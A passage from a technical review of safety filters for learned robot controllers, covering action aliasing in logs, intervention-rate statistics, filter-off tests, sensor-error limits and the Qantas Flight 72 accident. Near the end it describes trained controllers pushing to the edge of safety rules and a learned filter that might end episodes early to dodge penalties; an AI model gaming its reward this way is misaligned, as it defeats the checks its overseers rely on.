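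For the disc, an auditor could query the controller at every degree around the circle and would find the resting point at (4, 0). But the other 359 queries wouldn't rule out another resting point, because a network could behave differently somewhere between, say, 47 and 48 degrees.

To rule that out, the auditor needs a further assumption, such as a bound on how quickly the controller's output can change. For u = −x, the sideways part of the proposal changes by at most 3 units per radian, or about 0.026 over half a degree. At 1 degree from (4, 0), the sideways part is about 0.052, so it can't fall to zero within half a degree of that query. The same reasoning rules out resting points everywhere on the circle except near (2, 0) and (4, 0). At (2, 0) the proposal points away from the disc, and a similar bound on the outward part rules out a resting point nearby, so any resting point must lie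 on the one-degree arc around (4, 0).

Verification tools can sometimes provide a bound of this kind for a network, but the number of queries soon becomes impractical. A robot with 36 state variables has a boundary with 35 dimensions, and trying ten values in each would take 10³⁵ queries.

Boundary queries also miss some failures. A learned controller may have resting points of its own inside the safe set, like the controller that never moves the cart, and the filter leaves them unchanged. Loops and unbounded drift depend on whole runs rather than on the outputs at the boundary. Simulation can find them, but only from the starting states someone tries. If the network has a memory, it can produce different proposals in the same state, so each query must also specify the memory's contents.

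### Filters that also protect the goal

If outcomes matter, designers can have the filter enforce them too. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for tasks in which a robot has to reach a target without failing and then stay there safely for good, which the paper calls strict reach-avoid-stay.

The filter is computed in two stages. The first finds the part of the target where the robot can remain safely forever despite any disturbance within an assumed bound. The second finds the states from which the robot can reach that part without failing or first entering the rest of the target. At each step, among the actions that keep the robot in a state from which it can still succeed, the filter picks the one closest to the raw proposal.

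They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a trained adversary pushed it with forces of up to 30 newtons. The base controller only walked towards the far side. Each filter ran for 1,000 episodes:

| What the filter protects | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
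| Safety until the target is reached | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Safety, reaching the target and staying there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first and third filters kept the robot safe about equally often, but with the first it almost never crossed. The real robot also made the jump with the reach-avoid-stay filter. The difference was similar in simulated car races. With the safety-only filter, the car avoided collisions in 98.2 per cent of races and averaged 1.0 successful overtakes per race. With the reach-avoid-stay filter, it avoided collisions in 98.0 per cent of races and averaged 9.6 successful overtakes.

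The theorem behind the filter guarantees that the robot always remains able to complete the task, and that once it enters the part of the target where it can stay safely, it never leaves. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will get there, though these results might suggest that it does. If the cart is at x = 5 and its controller always proposes 0, the loading bay at x = 9 stays reachable, so a filter of this kind can let the cart stand still forever.

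A deadline can close that gap. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a filter that takes over from the base controller only when the machine is at risk of not reaching its target. Suppose the cart has a top speed of 2 metres per second and ten seconds to reach the bay. If the controller leaves it standing at x = 5, the filter can wait eight seconds before it has to drive the cart to the bay. An observer can predict where the cart will be at the deadline, but not what it will do before then.

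Besides a safety rule, these filters also need success and failure defined as numbers they can compute, a starting state from which success is possible, and disturbances that stay within the assumed bound. The theorem of Oh and colleagues also requires exact calculations, which aren't feasible for a robot with 36 state variables. They trained neural networks to approximate these calculations, and they say that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over. The robot failed in 13.1 per cent of episodes with the learned filter, but would never have failed with exact calculations and suitable starting states.

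In this experiment, protecting the outcome also moved most of the difficult work from the base controller into the filter, since a controller that only walks can't jump a gap. The filter is itself made of neural networks, so it wouldn't give an auditor a simple, proven component to check.

### What would settle the question

More research on filters is unlikely to change the answer for single actions, because a filter that allowed only one action in every state would itself be the controller.

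Mathematicians have not settled how far engineers can guarantee outcomes. Kiss and colleagues work out which starting states lead to the target for stable linear systems with two state variables, one actuator and one linear limit. In *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026) cover more state variables and give conditions that guarantee the system reaches the target from every starting state, but they describe the general case as an important open problem. For opaque controllers, the most useful result would be a theorem whose conditions an auditor could check without reading the network. The auditor might then use a bound on how fast the outputs change and a finite set of queries to prove that the filtered machine reaches its target from every state in a given region.

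To test how much this matters in practice, researchers could train a hundred controllers on one task, varying only the random seed, run them all behind the same verified filter, and record where each run ends. If nearly all of them reached the goal, observers could often predict outcomes without knowing much about the controller. Baheri and Wei's software agents finished anywhere from none to nearly all of their tasks behind the same shield, which suggests that the results could vary widely, but those agents also differed greatly in ability. The researchers could also query each controller on the boundary before running it, then check how many of the stalled runs they had predicted from the queries.

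## What filtered actions and intervention records reveal about the controller

An outside auditor may have only the machine's logs, without the access needed to query the controller. Whether those logs are evidence about the base controller depends on how the filter changes each proposed action and on what the operator records.

### How different proposals leave the same trace

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) coined the term action aliasing and worked out exactly which proposals become indistinguishable. They studied filters that, like the barrier filter, replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. They assumed that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so any weighted average of two safe actions is also safe.

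Let b be an action on the edge of this set. The normal cone at b contains every direction n for which

nᵀ(u − b) ≤ 0 for all safe actions u.

Here b is an action on the boundary of the set the filter allows, and n is a direction that points straight out of that set at b. If the controller proposes b + ζn, with ζ greater than zero, the filter executes b. All such proposals therefore have the same effect on the machine and earn the same reward.

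The cart at x = 8 can leave the safe set only through its upper end, so the filter changes proposals of 3, 5 and 50 to 2. A log of executed actions shows 2 for all three, just as it would for a proposal of exactly 2.

When an action consists of several numbers, the filter may hide what the controller proposed for only some of them. Suppose a drone's filter limits its velocity to 2 metres per second eastwards and 1 northwards. If the drone executes 2 east and 0.5 north, the controller must have proposed 0.5 north, and only the eastward proposal is uncertain. If it executes 2 east and 1 north, a corner of the allowed set, the controller could have proposed any higher speed in both directions.

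A filter of this kind always moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the set of safe actions, so any logged action strictly inside the set is exactly what the controller proposed. An action on the edge could be the controller's own proposal or the filter's correction. This makes the log ambiguous near danger, where an auditor most needs to know what the controller proposed.

Aliasing hampers training for the same reason, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that perfectly accurate reward estimates would not help, because they give all aliased proposals the same value. The problem may be less severe with inaccurate estimates. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalties for proposals of 3, 5 and 50 at x = 8 would be 1, 9 and 2,304. An auditor can also use the correction, adding it to the executed action to recover the raw proposal.

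### What switching filters and shields conceal

A switching filter loses more information at each intervention than a barrier filter. If the cart's filter acts once a second and its backup is "stop", proposals of 3, 5 and 50 at x = 8 all become 0. With the drone, a switching filter would discard the northward part of the proposal, which the barrier filter keeps. But a switching filter's interventions may be easier to spot, because if the controller seldom chooses to stop, a recorded stop probably came from the filter.

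*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how each filter design changes the distribution of executed actions. Replacing unsafe proposals with the nearest safe action concentrates the replacements at the edge of the safe set, while a fixed backup concentrates them at the backup action. Some filters choose the replacement at random, evenly across the safe set, so the executed action contains no information about the unsafe proposal it replaced.

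A shield that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses leaves no unsafe proposals to record. Suppose a network gives the velocities −1, 0, 1 and 2 a probability of 0.1 each at x = 8, and gives 5 a probability of 0.6. The shield removes 5 and rescales the others to 0.25 each. The log would show the controller choosing equally among four safe velocities, with no interventions. An auditor could learn of its preference for 5 only from the probabilities before rescaling. Even those may be uninformative if the shield was on throughout training, because the network would never have tried 5 in that state.

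Intervention rates are also hard to compare between designs. For filters that replace or correct actions, Krasowski and colleagues measure the share of steps at which the filter changed the action. For filters that limit the agent's options before it chooses, they measure the size of the set of allowed actions relative to its size at the machine's resting state. This ratio depends on which states the machine visited and doesn't count unsafe choices.

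In a simulated drone task, a filter that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones intervened much less often than one that changed them to the nearest safe action, although both used the same safe set. The controllers had trained with different filters, so the difference could come from the filters themselves or from what the controllers learned with them.

### Three kinds of record

Two controllers that start from x = 6 behind the barrier filter illustrate what each kind of record reveals about a controller. One proposes 12 − x and the other proposes 15 − 1.5x. The filter's limit is 10 − x.

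| Position | Proposal of 12 − x | Proposal of 15 − 1.5x | Executed velocity in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without the filter, the first controller hits the wall, while the second slows down as it approaches and never reaches it.

A log of executed actions alone is the least useful record. The two controllers produce identical logs, and so would a third that proposed 10 − x and never needed correcting. Such a log is good evidence about the composed controller, but it can stay the same while the base controller changes completely. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained three robots behind a filter, the robots never collided in training. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers also tested the current policy without the filter. At first it collided in almost every episode, but by the last 100,000 steps it collided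 in only about 5 per cent of them. The collision record from training did not show this improvement.

If the record also flags each intervention, an auditor can distinguish the controller that proposes 10 − x from the other two. But the filter corrects both of the others at every step, so the auditor still can't tell which one would hit the wall. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters compare a safety margin with a threshold and then either pass the action or change it. A flag records the result of that comparison but not the margin.

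The best of the three records contains the raw proposal, the state and the active constraint (the rule that forced the correction). In the example, the first controller's proposal always exceeds the limit by 2, while the second's excess shrinks to zero as the cart nears the wall. An auditor needs the state because a proposal of 3 is safe at x = 5 but unsafe at x = 8. The auditor also needs the active constraint because a hundred corrections to protect a motor are less worrying than a hundred to protect a person. Wang's separate measurements of the barrier filter and the guard served a similar purpose.

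With this record, an auditor can also work out whether a stricter or looser filter would have accepted each proposal. This works only one step at a time, because a different filter would have led the machine to different states afterwards.

Keeping raw proposals doesn't necessarily require new equipment. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways of storing experience for training, some of which include the raw proposal, while others keep only the executed action. An auditor can also recompute the proposals later if the operator has kept the network's inputs and exact version, and if the network always gives the same output for the same input.

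### A thousand episodes without an intervention

Suppose a filter doesn't intervene in any of 1,000 independent episodes. If p is the chance of at least one intervention in an episode, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If the filter did not intervene in any of 1,000 episodes, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the intervention rate is at most 0.3 per cent per episode, meaning that a higher rate would have produced this record less than 5 per cent of the time. For n episodes without an intervention, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 such episodes. If one of the 1,000 episodes had included an intervention, the limit would have risen to about 0.47 per cent.

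The episodes have to be independent. A thousand steps of one run don't qualify, and neither do a thousand repeats of a simulation that always starts in the same state and has no randomness. Engineers also can't pick a controller because its log has no interventions and then apply the formula to that log. If they train 20 controllers that each have a true intervention rate of 0.3 per cent, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through 1,000 episodes without an intervention.

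When these requirements hold, a clean record limits how likely the base controller is to break the rule when running alone. If the filter catches every unsafe proposal, the controller can't break the rule without first proposing something the filter would have blocked. Until that proposal, the filtered and unfiltered runs are the same. The chance of a violation without the filter is therefore at most the chance of an intervention with it, which here is at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

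The conclusion holds only for the same controller, starting states, surroundings and episode length, and it assumes that the controller can't detect whether the filter is on. For example, suppose a cart's controller proposes 9 − x when the cart's position x is at most 9, and 5 when x is greater than 9. If every episode starts below 9, the cart approaches the loading bay and never passes it, so the filter never intervenes. Ten thousand such episodes would not reveal that, without a filter, the cart would speed into the wall if someone pushed it to 9.2.

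After the filter's first correction, the machine follows a path that the controller alone would not have taken, so the record also doesn't show where the controller would have gone. The log of the controller that proposes 12 − x contains no position beyond 10, because the filter never let the cart go there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that, for robots that learn from demonstrations, the states a filtered robot visits depend on the policy, the filter and the environment together. If any of these changes, an old record can become a poor guide to how the robot will behave.

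### Running the controller without its filter

A filter-off test supplies some of this missing information. Engineers should use the same starting states and disturbances as in the filtered runs, so that they can attribute any difference to the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They trained each kind of controller five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states. The highest possible score was 250. The penalty weight in the table determined how much the controllers lost in training for each correction.

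| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the scores were close and no controller broke a constraint. The two controllers that scored best with the filter did worst without it. The controllers with a penalty weight of 10 had the same average score in both tests, but their scores varied more than three times as much without the filter. Every kind of controller broke constraints without the filter, though larger penalties led to fewer violations.

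*CBF-RL* reports a similar gap in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. With the filter on, a policy trained with the filter alone reached the goal 98.8 per cent of the time, and one also trained with a safety reward reached it 99.0 per cent. With the filter off, their success rates were 38.7 and 92.7 per cent.

Filter-off tests also have limits. The simulator may not model the machine accurately, and testing on real hardware could destroy the hardware. The tests cover only the starting states and disturbances that the testers chose. Once the controller leaves the safe set, it may also reach states it did not encounter in training. A test can show that the controller fails in those states, but not whether it learned a bad rule for them or no rule.

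The usual test also turns the filter off for the whole episode, while a real filter might miss only a single check. Engineers can test that case by starting the simulator at a logged intervention, letting one raw proposal through and then turning the filter back on. This test requires the raw proposals, which is another reason to keep them.

### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues planned to remove their filter. Besides testing the policy, they looked for a measurement made during training that would predict whether it could run safely without the filter.

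Their method, filter distillation, first trains the policy on the actions that the filter allowed the robots to execute. The researchers then construct artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. In each state, a simple goal-seeking controller proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the result. These states supply the near-collisions that are missing from filtered runs, without putting any robot in danger.

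Distilled policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 300 episodes in the setting where the SAC policy collided in 98.3 per cent of unfiltered episodes. They also had none in 1,800 episodes across six settings. By the formula above, their collision rate for that mix of settings is at most about 0.17 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit for any one setting is about 1 per cent, because each had only 300 episodes. Policies that could see the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the hardest settings.

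The researchers connect training to safety through a chain of bounds:

1. The distillation loss measures the average squared gap between the policy's actions and the filter's answers in the sampled states.
2. This gap limits the residual, ν, which is the amount by which the policy's action breaks the filter's condition. For the cart, ν is the excess of the proposed velocity over 10 − x, or zero if there is no excess.
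3. If the residual never exceeds some value ν̄, the barrier function h never falls below −ν̄/α, where α is the filter's rate constant.
4. If the filter keeps a margin ρ between its own limit and a real collision, there is no collision as long as the residual stays below αρ.

The controller that proposes 12 − x has a residual of 2 everywhere, and α is 1 here. The third step then implies that h, the distance to the filter's limit, can't fall below −2, so the cart can't pass x = 12. With nothing in the way, it would come to rest there. If the engineers had set the filter's limit 2.5 metres in front of the real wall, the cart would have been safe even without the filter.

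A residual is seldom small in every state, so the last result concerns probabilities. At any step, the chance of a collision with a given object is at most

C × (average of ν² over the sampled states) / (αρ)².

The constant C allows for the difference between the sampled states and those the policy visits when it runs alone. The bound is useful only if the sampled states include the kinds of danger the policy will encounter. It also applies only to robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. For robots that control their acceleration, the error from acting in discrete time steps can consume most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

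The researchers audited 75 trained policies, running each for 100 episodes without a filter. The inequalities held in every case they checked, as a correct proof requires, so the rank correlations between the measurements are more informative. A rank correlation equals 1 when two measures put the policies in the same order. For the 21 policies with direct velocity control, the correlation was 0.97 between the loss and the gap, 0.98 between the gap and the residual, 0.88 between the residual and the collision rate, and 0.86 between the loss and the collision rate.

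These correlations are high, but some individual predictions were poor:

| Policy and test scene | Distillation loss | Residual in sampled states | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, local sensing, 5 robots, 4 obstacles | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| The same policies, 16 robots, 2 obstacles | 0.012 | 0.05 | 16.3% |
| Distilled, full view, 3 robots, 8 obstacles | 0.327 | 0.38 | 98.0% |
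| SAC, 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 0.938 | 0.78 | 100% |
| CBF-RL method, 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 1.459 | 0.81 | 22.0% |

The policy trained with the CBF-RL method had the largest loss in the table but far fewer collisions than the SAC policy. In the states it visited, its average residual was only 0.04. Policies trained this way reached almost none of their goals in these scenes, so they may have avoided difficult places.

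In the first two rows, the same policies had the same measurements but collided over twenty times as often when sixteen robots shared the arena. In another comparison, the researchers varied how much weight training gave to imitating the filter. None of the resulting policies collided in 300 episodes with three robots, but with sixteen robots their collision rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for the highest weight to 36.0 per cent for the lowest.

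The audit supports querying a controller more strongly than it supports reading the controller's logs. The researchers had the policies and the filter, and chose states near collisions to compare them. An operator's log contains only the states the machine visited. An auditor with the raw proposals could calculate the same residuals from that log, but might find few dangerous states in it.

### Reading frequent, rare and absent interventions

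Frequent interventions show that the controller hasn't learned to stay within the filter's limits in those conditions, but they don't show that it would cause an accident without the filter. The filter corrects even the harmless controller 15 − 1.5x at every step. Krasowski and colleagues note that a provably safe filter may reject safe actions, though it never accepts unsafe ones. The task also affects how often the filter intervenes. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' tests, the shortest route ran close to obstacles, so the best safe action was usually at the edge of what the filter allowed. A controller that optimizes for speed in such a task will need many small corrections. The size of the corrections and a test with the filter off can help distinguish this case from a dangerous one.

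Rare interventions are harder to interpret. The filter's limit may be loose. If the cart's limit were 20 − 2x instead of 10 − x, the filter would still keep the cart from the wall, but would never correct the controller 15 − 1.5x. It would correct the dangerous controller, 12 − x, only beyond x = 8. If the operators ended every run before that point, the log would show no interventions for the dangerous controller. A low rate can also hide a serious fault, because one intervention in a thousand episodes may have prevented a crash.

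The meaning of a low intervention rate depends on how the controller was trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes policies that run with the filter only after training, policies that train with it and may come to rely on it, and policies that also lose reward for proposing unsafe actions. Wu and colleagues trained their robots with the same filter they would later use, so that the robots would learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. If the filter rarely intervenes on such a policy, the policy may have adapted to that particular filter, and an auditor shouldn't assume that it would stay within a different limit.

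A record with no interventions supports the 0.3 per cent bound if it covers 1,000 independent episodes and the filter checked every proposal. Auditors should confirm that the filter and its log were working, for example by feeding in a few proposals known to be unsafe. They should also check whether the design could have produced an intervention, since a shield placed before the agent never records one.

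Researchers could test how well such records predict unfiltered behaviour by training several hundred controllers on one task with different algorithms, penalties and random seeds. Hamilton and colleagues tested 880 agents, so this scale is feasible. Each controller would run behind the same filter while the researchers kept all three kinds of record. Separate teams would each receive one kind of record and predict how often each controller would break the rule without the filter. The researchers would then check the predictions by running the controllers with the filter off, in both the original conditions and harder ones. They could also repeat the study with a looser filter.

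Operators could keep only the intervention flags if these predicted violations nearly as well as raw proposals did. If even raw proposals failed to predict behaviour in harder conditions, auditors would need access to the controller itself. The sixteen-robot tests make that failure seem likely, because policies with equally clean records in the easier scene later collided at very different rates.

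## Whether the guarantee holds when sensors, models or rules are wrong

An operator who can rely on the filter completely has little need to know how the controller would behave without it. But a filter's proof applies to a real machine only if its premises are true there. Five premises matter most, and each can fail for the cart:

- The filter knows the state. If the sensor gives x = 8 when the cart is really at 8.3, a filter that acts once a second allows a velocity of 2, and the cart moves to 10.3.
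- The model of the machine is right, or its error stays within a known bound. If a commanded velocity of 2 actually produces 2.2, the cart moves from 8 to 10.2.
- The actuators are strong enough. If the cart is at x = 4, moving at 6 metres per second, and worn brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 metres to stop and has 6.
- The computation finishes in time. At x = 5 the filter allows a velocity of 5, which takes the cart to the wall in one second. If the next check is half a second late and the motor keeps following the old command, the cart reaches 12.5.
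- The rule covers the harm in question. A rule about the wall doesn't protect a person standing at x = 9.

In their survey, Wabersich and colleagues explicitly assume direct measurements of the state and, in the first half, a perfect model of the machine. They warn that model errors and outside disturbances can void the guarantee. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* points out that standard barrier filters also assume full perception of the surroundings.

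When one of the filter's assumptions is false, safety again depends on the base controller, as it does when a check is missed. If the cart's position estimate can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a controller that stops at the loading bay at x = 9 is still safe, but one that continues to x = 9.9 may drive the cart into the wall.

### How sensor errors defeat a filter

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated 1,000 flights of a quadrotor past an obstacle, with an error in the drone's estimate of its own state. With small errors, 0.1 per cent of flights using a standard barrier filter became unsafe. When the errors could be three times as large, 17.7 per cent became unsafe with the filter and 81.9 per cent without one.

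They also tested a real four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With the standard filter, it collided in three of ten trials.

One remedy is to add a safety margin to the filter's condition. Three existing filters that do this still let between 3.8 and 15.7 per cent of the quadrotor flights become unsafe at the larger error. Another remedy is to require a single action that is safe for every state the machine might be in. A filter that does this had no unsafe flights, but it took 45.28 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.47 for the standard filter. It was also slow to reach the goal in a simpler task, because it had difficulty selecting a direction round the obstacle.

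Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that uses the worst case for how the safety margin would change on its own, but the estimated state for the effect of the action. It had no unsafe flights and took 2.27 milliseconds per step. The guarantee can fail if the action has a worse effect in the true state than in the estimated one. A further calculation checks each chosen action for this, and an action that passes meets the barrier condition in every state within the error bound. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. It took 0.57 milliseconds per step, had no unsafe flights and kept the real robot safe in all ten trials, but it has no formal guarantee.

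Both versions need a known bound on the error. In the robot trials, the researchers could set a bound that covered the drift they measured and the error they added. A machine that uses a neural network to estimate its state from camera images is harder to protect. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the error of such a network as an unknown function of the state, and states that ignoring it can lead to violations of the safety rule.

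### When two states look alike

Better algorithms can't fully make up for poor sensors. Wan and colleagues show that a filter must certify a whole set of actions to give a guarantee for every controller, and they prove a limit on what any such filter can achieve.

Suppose the cart is at either 8.0 or 8.1, and the filter acts once a second. A velocity of 2 is safe at 8.0 but takes the cart past the wall from 8.1. The theorem relates three quantities:

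- The risk is the chance that the filter certifies an unsafe action when the cart is at 8.1.
- The rate of needless refusal is the chance that the filter refuses a velocity of 2 when the cart is at 8.0.
- The distinguishability is the largest difference between the two positions in the probability of any event in the filter's data. It is 0 if the data look the same from both positions and 1 if the filter could always tell them apart.

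Theorem 2 is then

risk + needless refusal + distinguishability ≥ 1.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the distinguishability is 0.3 and the filter admits a velocity of 2 at 8.0 with probability 0.9, so the rate of needless refusal is 0.1. Moving the cart to 8.1 can change the probability of any decision by at most 0.3, so the filter must still admit a velocity of 2 there with probability at least 0.6. That velocity is unsafe at 8.1, so the risk is at least 0.6. To reduce the risk to 0.01 with the same sensor data, the filter could admit the useful action at 8.0 with probability at most 0.31.

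More measurements sometimes help. Suppose the cart stands still and its sensor's readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Under a formula from Wan and colleagues, the distinguishability after T readings is at most 0.1√T, which is 0.3 after nine readings. To admit the useful action 90 per cent of the time at a risk of 1 per cent, the filter needs a distinguishability of at least 0.89, which takes at least 80 readings. If no sensor responds to the difference between two states, the distinguishability stays at zero however many readings the filter takes.

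The theorem doesn't rule out operating such a machine safely. Wan and colleagues allow three ways out:

1. Engineers can prove in advance that the dangerous state never occurs. If notches in the track hold the cart only at whole metres, it can't be at 8.1.
2. The filter can allow only actions that are safe in both states. For the cart, these are velocities up to 1.9.
3. If no action is safe in both states, the filter can hand over to a backup that engineers have certified separately.

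The second option has little downside for the cart, but it may not be available in other situations. If an obstacle could be slightly to a drone's left or slightly to its right, there may be no turn that is safe in both cases, and the drone then has to use its backup. Engineers can also accept a small risk, but then they lose the guarantee against the worst case.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

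The switching filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses a trained neural network to represent its safe set. The network gives each state a number, and states with a number of zero or less are certified. A verification program checks that every certified state obeys the rule and that the backup controller always takes the machine from one certified state to another.

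The program checks the second condition only for a neural-network approximation of how the machine moves under the backup. The safety theorem assumes that this approximation is exact throughout the certified set. The filter checks the base controller's proposals against the machine's known equations, so errors in the approximation matter only when the backup takes over.

The suggested remedy is to verify the second condition with a margin. If a network predicted the cart's next position to within 0.1 metres, engineers would prove that the predicted position never exceeds 9.9 metres. They would still need evidence for the 0.1-metre bound. The network's average error on test data isn't enough, because the proof requires a bound on the largest error.

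The researchers tested their filter on a simulated racing car with steering delays and disturbances. The base controller collided in all five runs and the backup alone in four, but the car with the filter never collided. The proof doesn't fully explain this result. The verified model kept the width of the free corridor constant, although obstacles change it. The car also braked whenever its predicted state left the certified set, which the theorem doesn't cover. Five runs are also weak evidence, since five runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

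Some filters are learned for machines whose equations are unknown. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to output the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in each state. For the cart, this boundary would be u = 10 − x.

In one version, the network learns from examples that record whether applying an action for a short time takes the machine out of a predefined safe set. For a pole-on-cart task, the researchers designed this set by hand and checked it by simulating many runs, so the filter is supported by tests rather than a proof. The other version needs no safe set but learns by trial and error, so it breaks the rule during training.

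On the pole task, the filter trained on examples allowed no violations, and the one trained by trial and error allowed far fewer than a standard method that penalizes violations. On a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, a safe set was too hard to design, so Lavanakul and colleagues used only trial and error. Violations were then about as common as with the standard method. They report that the base controller led the robot into different states from those in the filter's training. A learned filter's reliability can thus depend on the base controller, which engineers hoped to avoid by using a filter.

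### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a protective system acting on false data caused an accident on an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011). The flight computers suddenly pitched the nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

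The system was meant to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. The computers received this angle from three units. They normally averaged the first two values and used the third as a check. If either of the first two differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without comparing the three values again.

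The first unit began to send brief false spikes of about 50.6 degrees, while the true angle was about 2.3. The first spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another spike was present when the wait ended. The computers then averaged 50.6 and 2.3 and calculated an angle of about 26 degrees. The ATSB found that two protective functions responded together, one moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls did not affect the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

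The manufacturer had reviewed, simulated and tested the design without finding this flaw. Each computer also checked its calculations by doing them twice, with software from two separate teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, and both versions accepted the false angle. Sha and colleagues saw the same weakness in majority voting, where copies of a program share its design errors.

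Flight 72 shows that a layer with authority over the controls can cause an accident when its estimate of the state is wrong, although the aircraft had no learned controller and its protective system wasn't a filter with a mathematical proof of the kind discussed here. It also shows a drawback of the no-bypass rule, which keeps a bad controller from evading the filter but also prevents a good one from correcting the filter's mistakes.

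The accident is weak evidence that such failures are common. It was the only known case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours. The designers had also limited what the protective functions could do near the ground, and the ATSB considered a worse outcome from this flaw very unlikely. But a newly developed robot with one camera and a learned perception system doesn't have three independent units or decades of flight data.

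### Harms outside the rule

A filter enforces only the rule its designers wrote down. Wabersich and colleagues describe safety as keeping the system's state within fixed limits, and many harms are hard to express in that form.

Suppose the cart carries an open tank of acid, and its controller earns reward for fast trips. The controller learns to start and stop as sharply as it can, and the acid spills. The filter checks only that the cart doesn't go past the wall, so it passes every action, and the log shows no violations or interventions.

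The designers can add a rule that the cart must never brake at more than 1 metre per second squared. But at x = 8 and a speed of 3 metres per second, a cart braking that gently needs 4.5 metres to stop and has only 2, so it can't obey both rules. Engineers have to compute a new safe set for the two rules together instead of combining two filters that are each correct alone.

Training can make a gap in the safety rule more dangerous because it pushes the controller towards whatever earns the most reward. Oh and colleagues proved that, with a perfect filter, training can converge to the best policy that the rule allows. If reward rises towards the edge of the safe set, that policy will operate at the edge, where a small sensor or model error is most likely to matter. Lavanakul and colleagues chose two of their pole tasks to bring the cart closer to its limit of 0.5 metres from the centre. One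 rewarded the controller for holding the cart at 0.4 metres, and the other for moving it fast.

Filters trained by reinforcement learning can exploit gaps in the same way. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that includes a penalty for ending an episode early. Without this penalty, the filter might learn to end episodes early to avoid later penalties.

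In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car's controller heavily at first and less as training went on, while the controller's outputs became smoother. This suggests that constant conflict between controller and filter is avoidable. But a controller that needs no corrections can still operate right at the limit, as the cart controller that proposes 10 − x does.

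### Margins, error bounds and monitoring

Much of the research on safety filters tries to replace each premise with a weaker one. For model errors, Wabersich and colleagues describe three approaches. Engineers can tighten the limits by an amount they tune by hand, which often works but guarantees nothing. They can design the filter to be safe for every error within a known bound. For example, if the cart's true velocity is within 10 per cent of the commanded one, the filter can enforce u ≤ (10 − x)/1.1, which gives about 1.82 at x = 8. Or they can use data to estimate an error bound that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, and the machine then stays safe with at least that probability.

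The third approach is easy to misuse. The proof requires a bound that holds for all states and actions at once, but a common calculation gives 95 per cent confidence for each state and action separately. Wan and colleagues point out a similar mistake with sensors. If a filter uses a 95 per cent interval for each of 13 state variables and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 contain the true values is only about 51 per cent.

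The other premises also have partial remedies. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) offers guarantees for machines with both limited actuators and imperfect state estimates. If designers soften a predictive filter's limits, as Wang did with a barrier filter, it can still act when it finds no safe plan. But Wabersich and colleagues note that the machine may then never return to its safe set. When a computation runs late, the filter can follow a stored safe plan, as Mehmood and colleagues' filter does.

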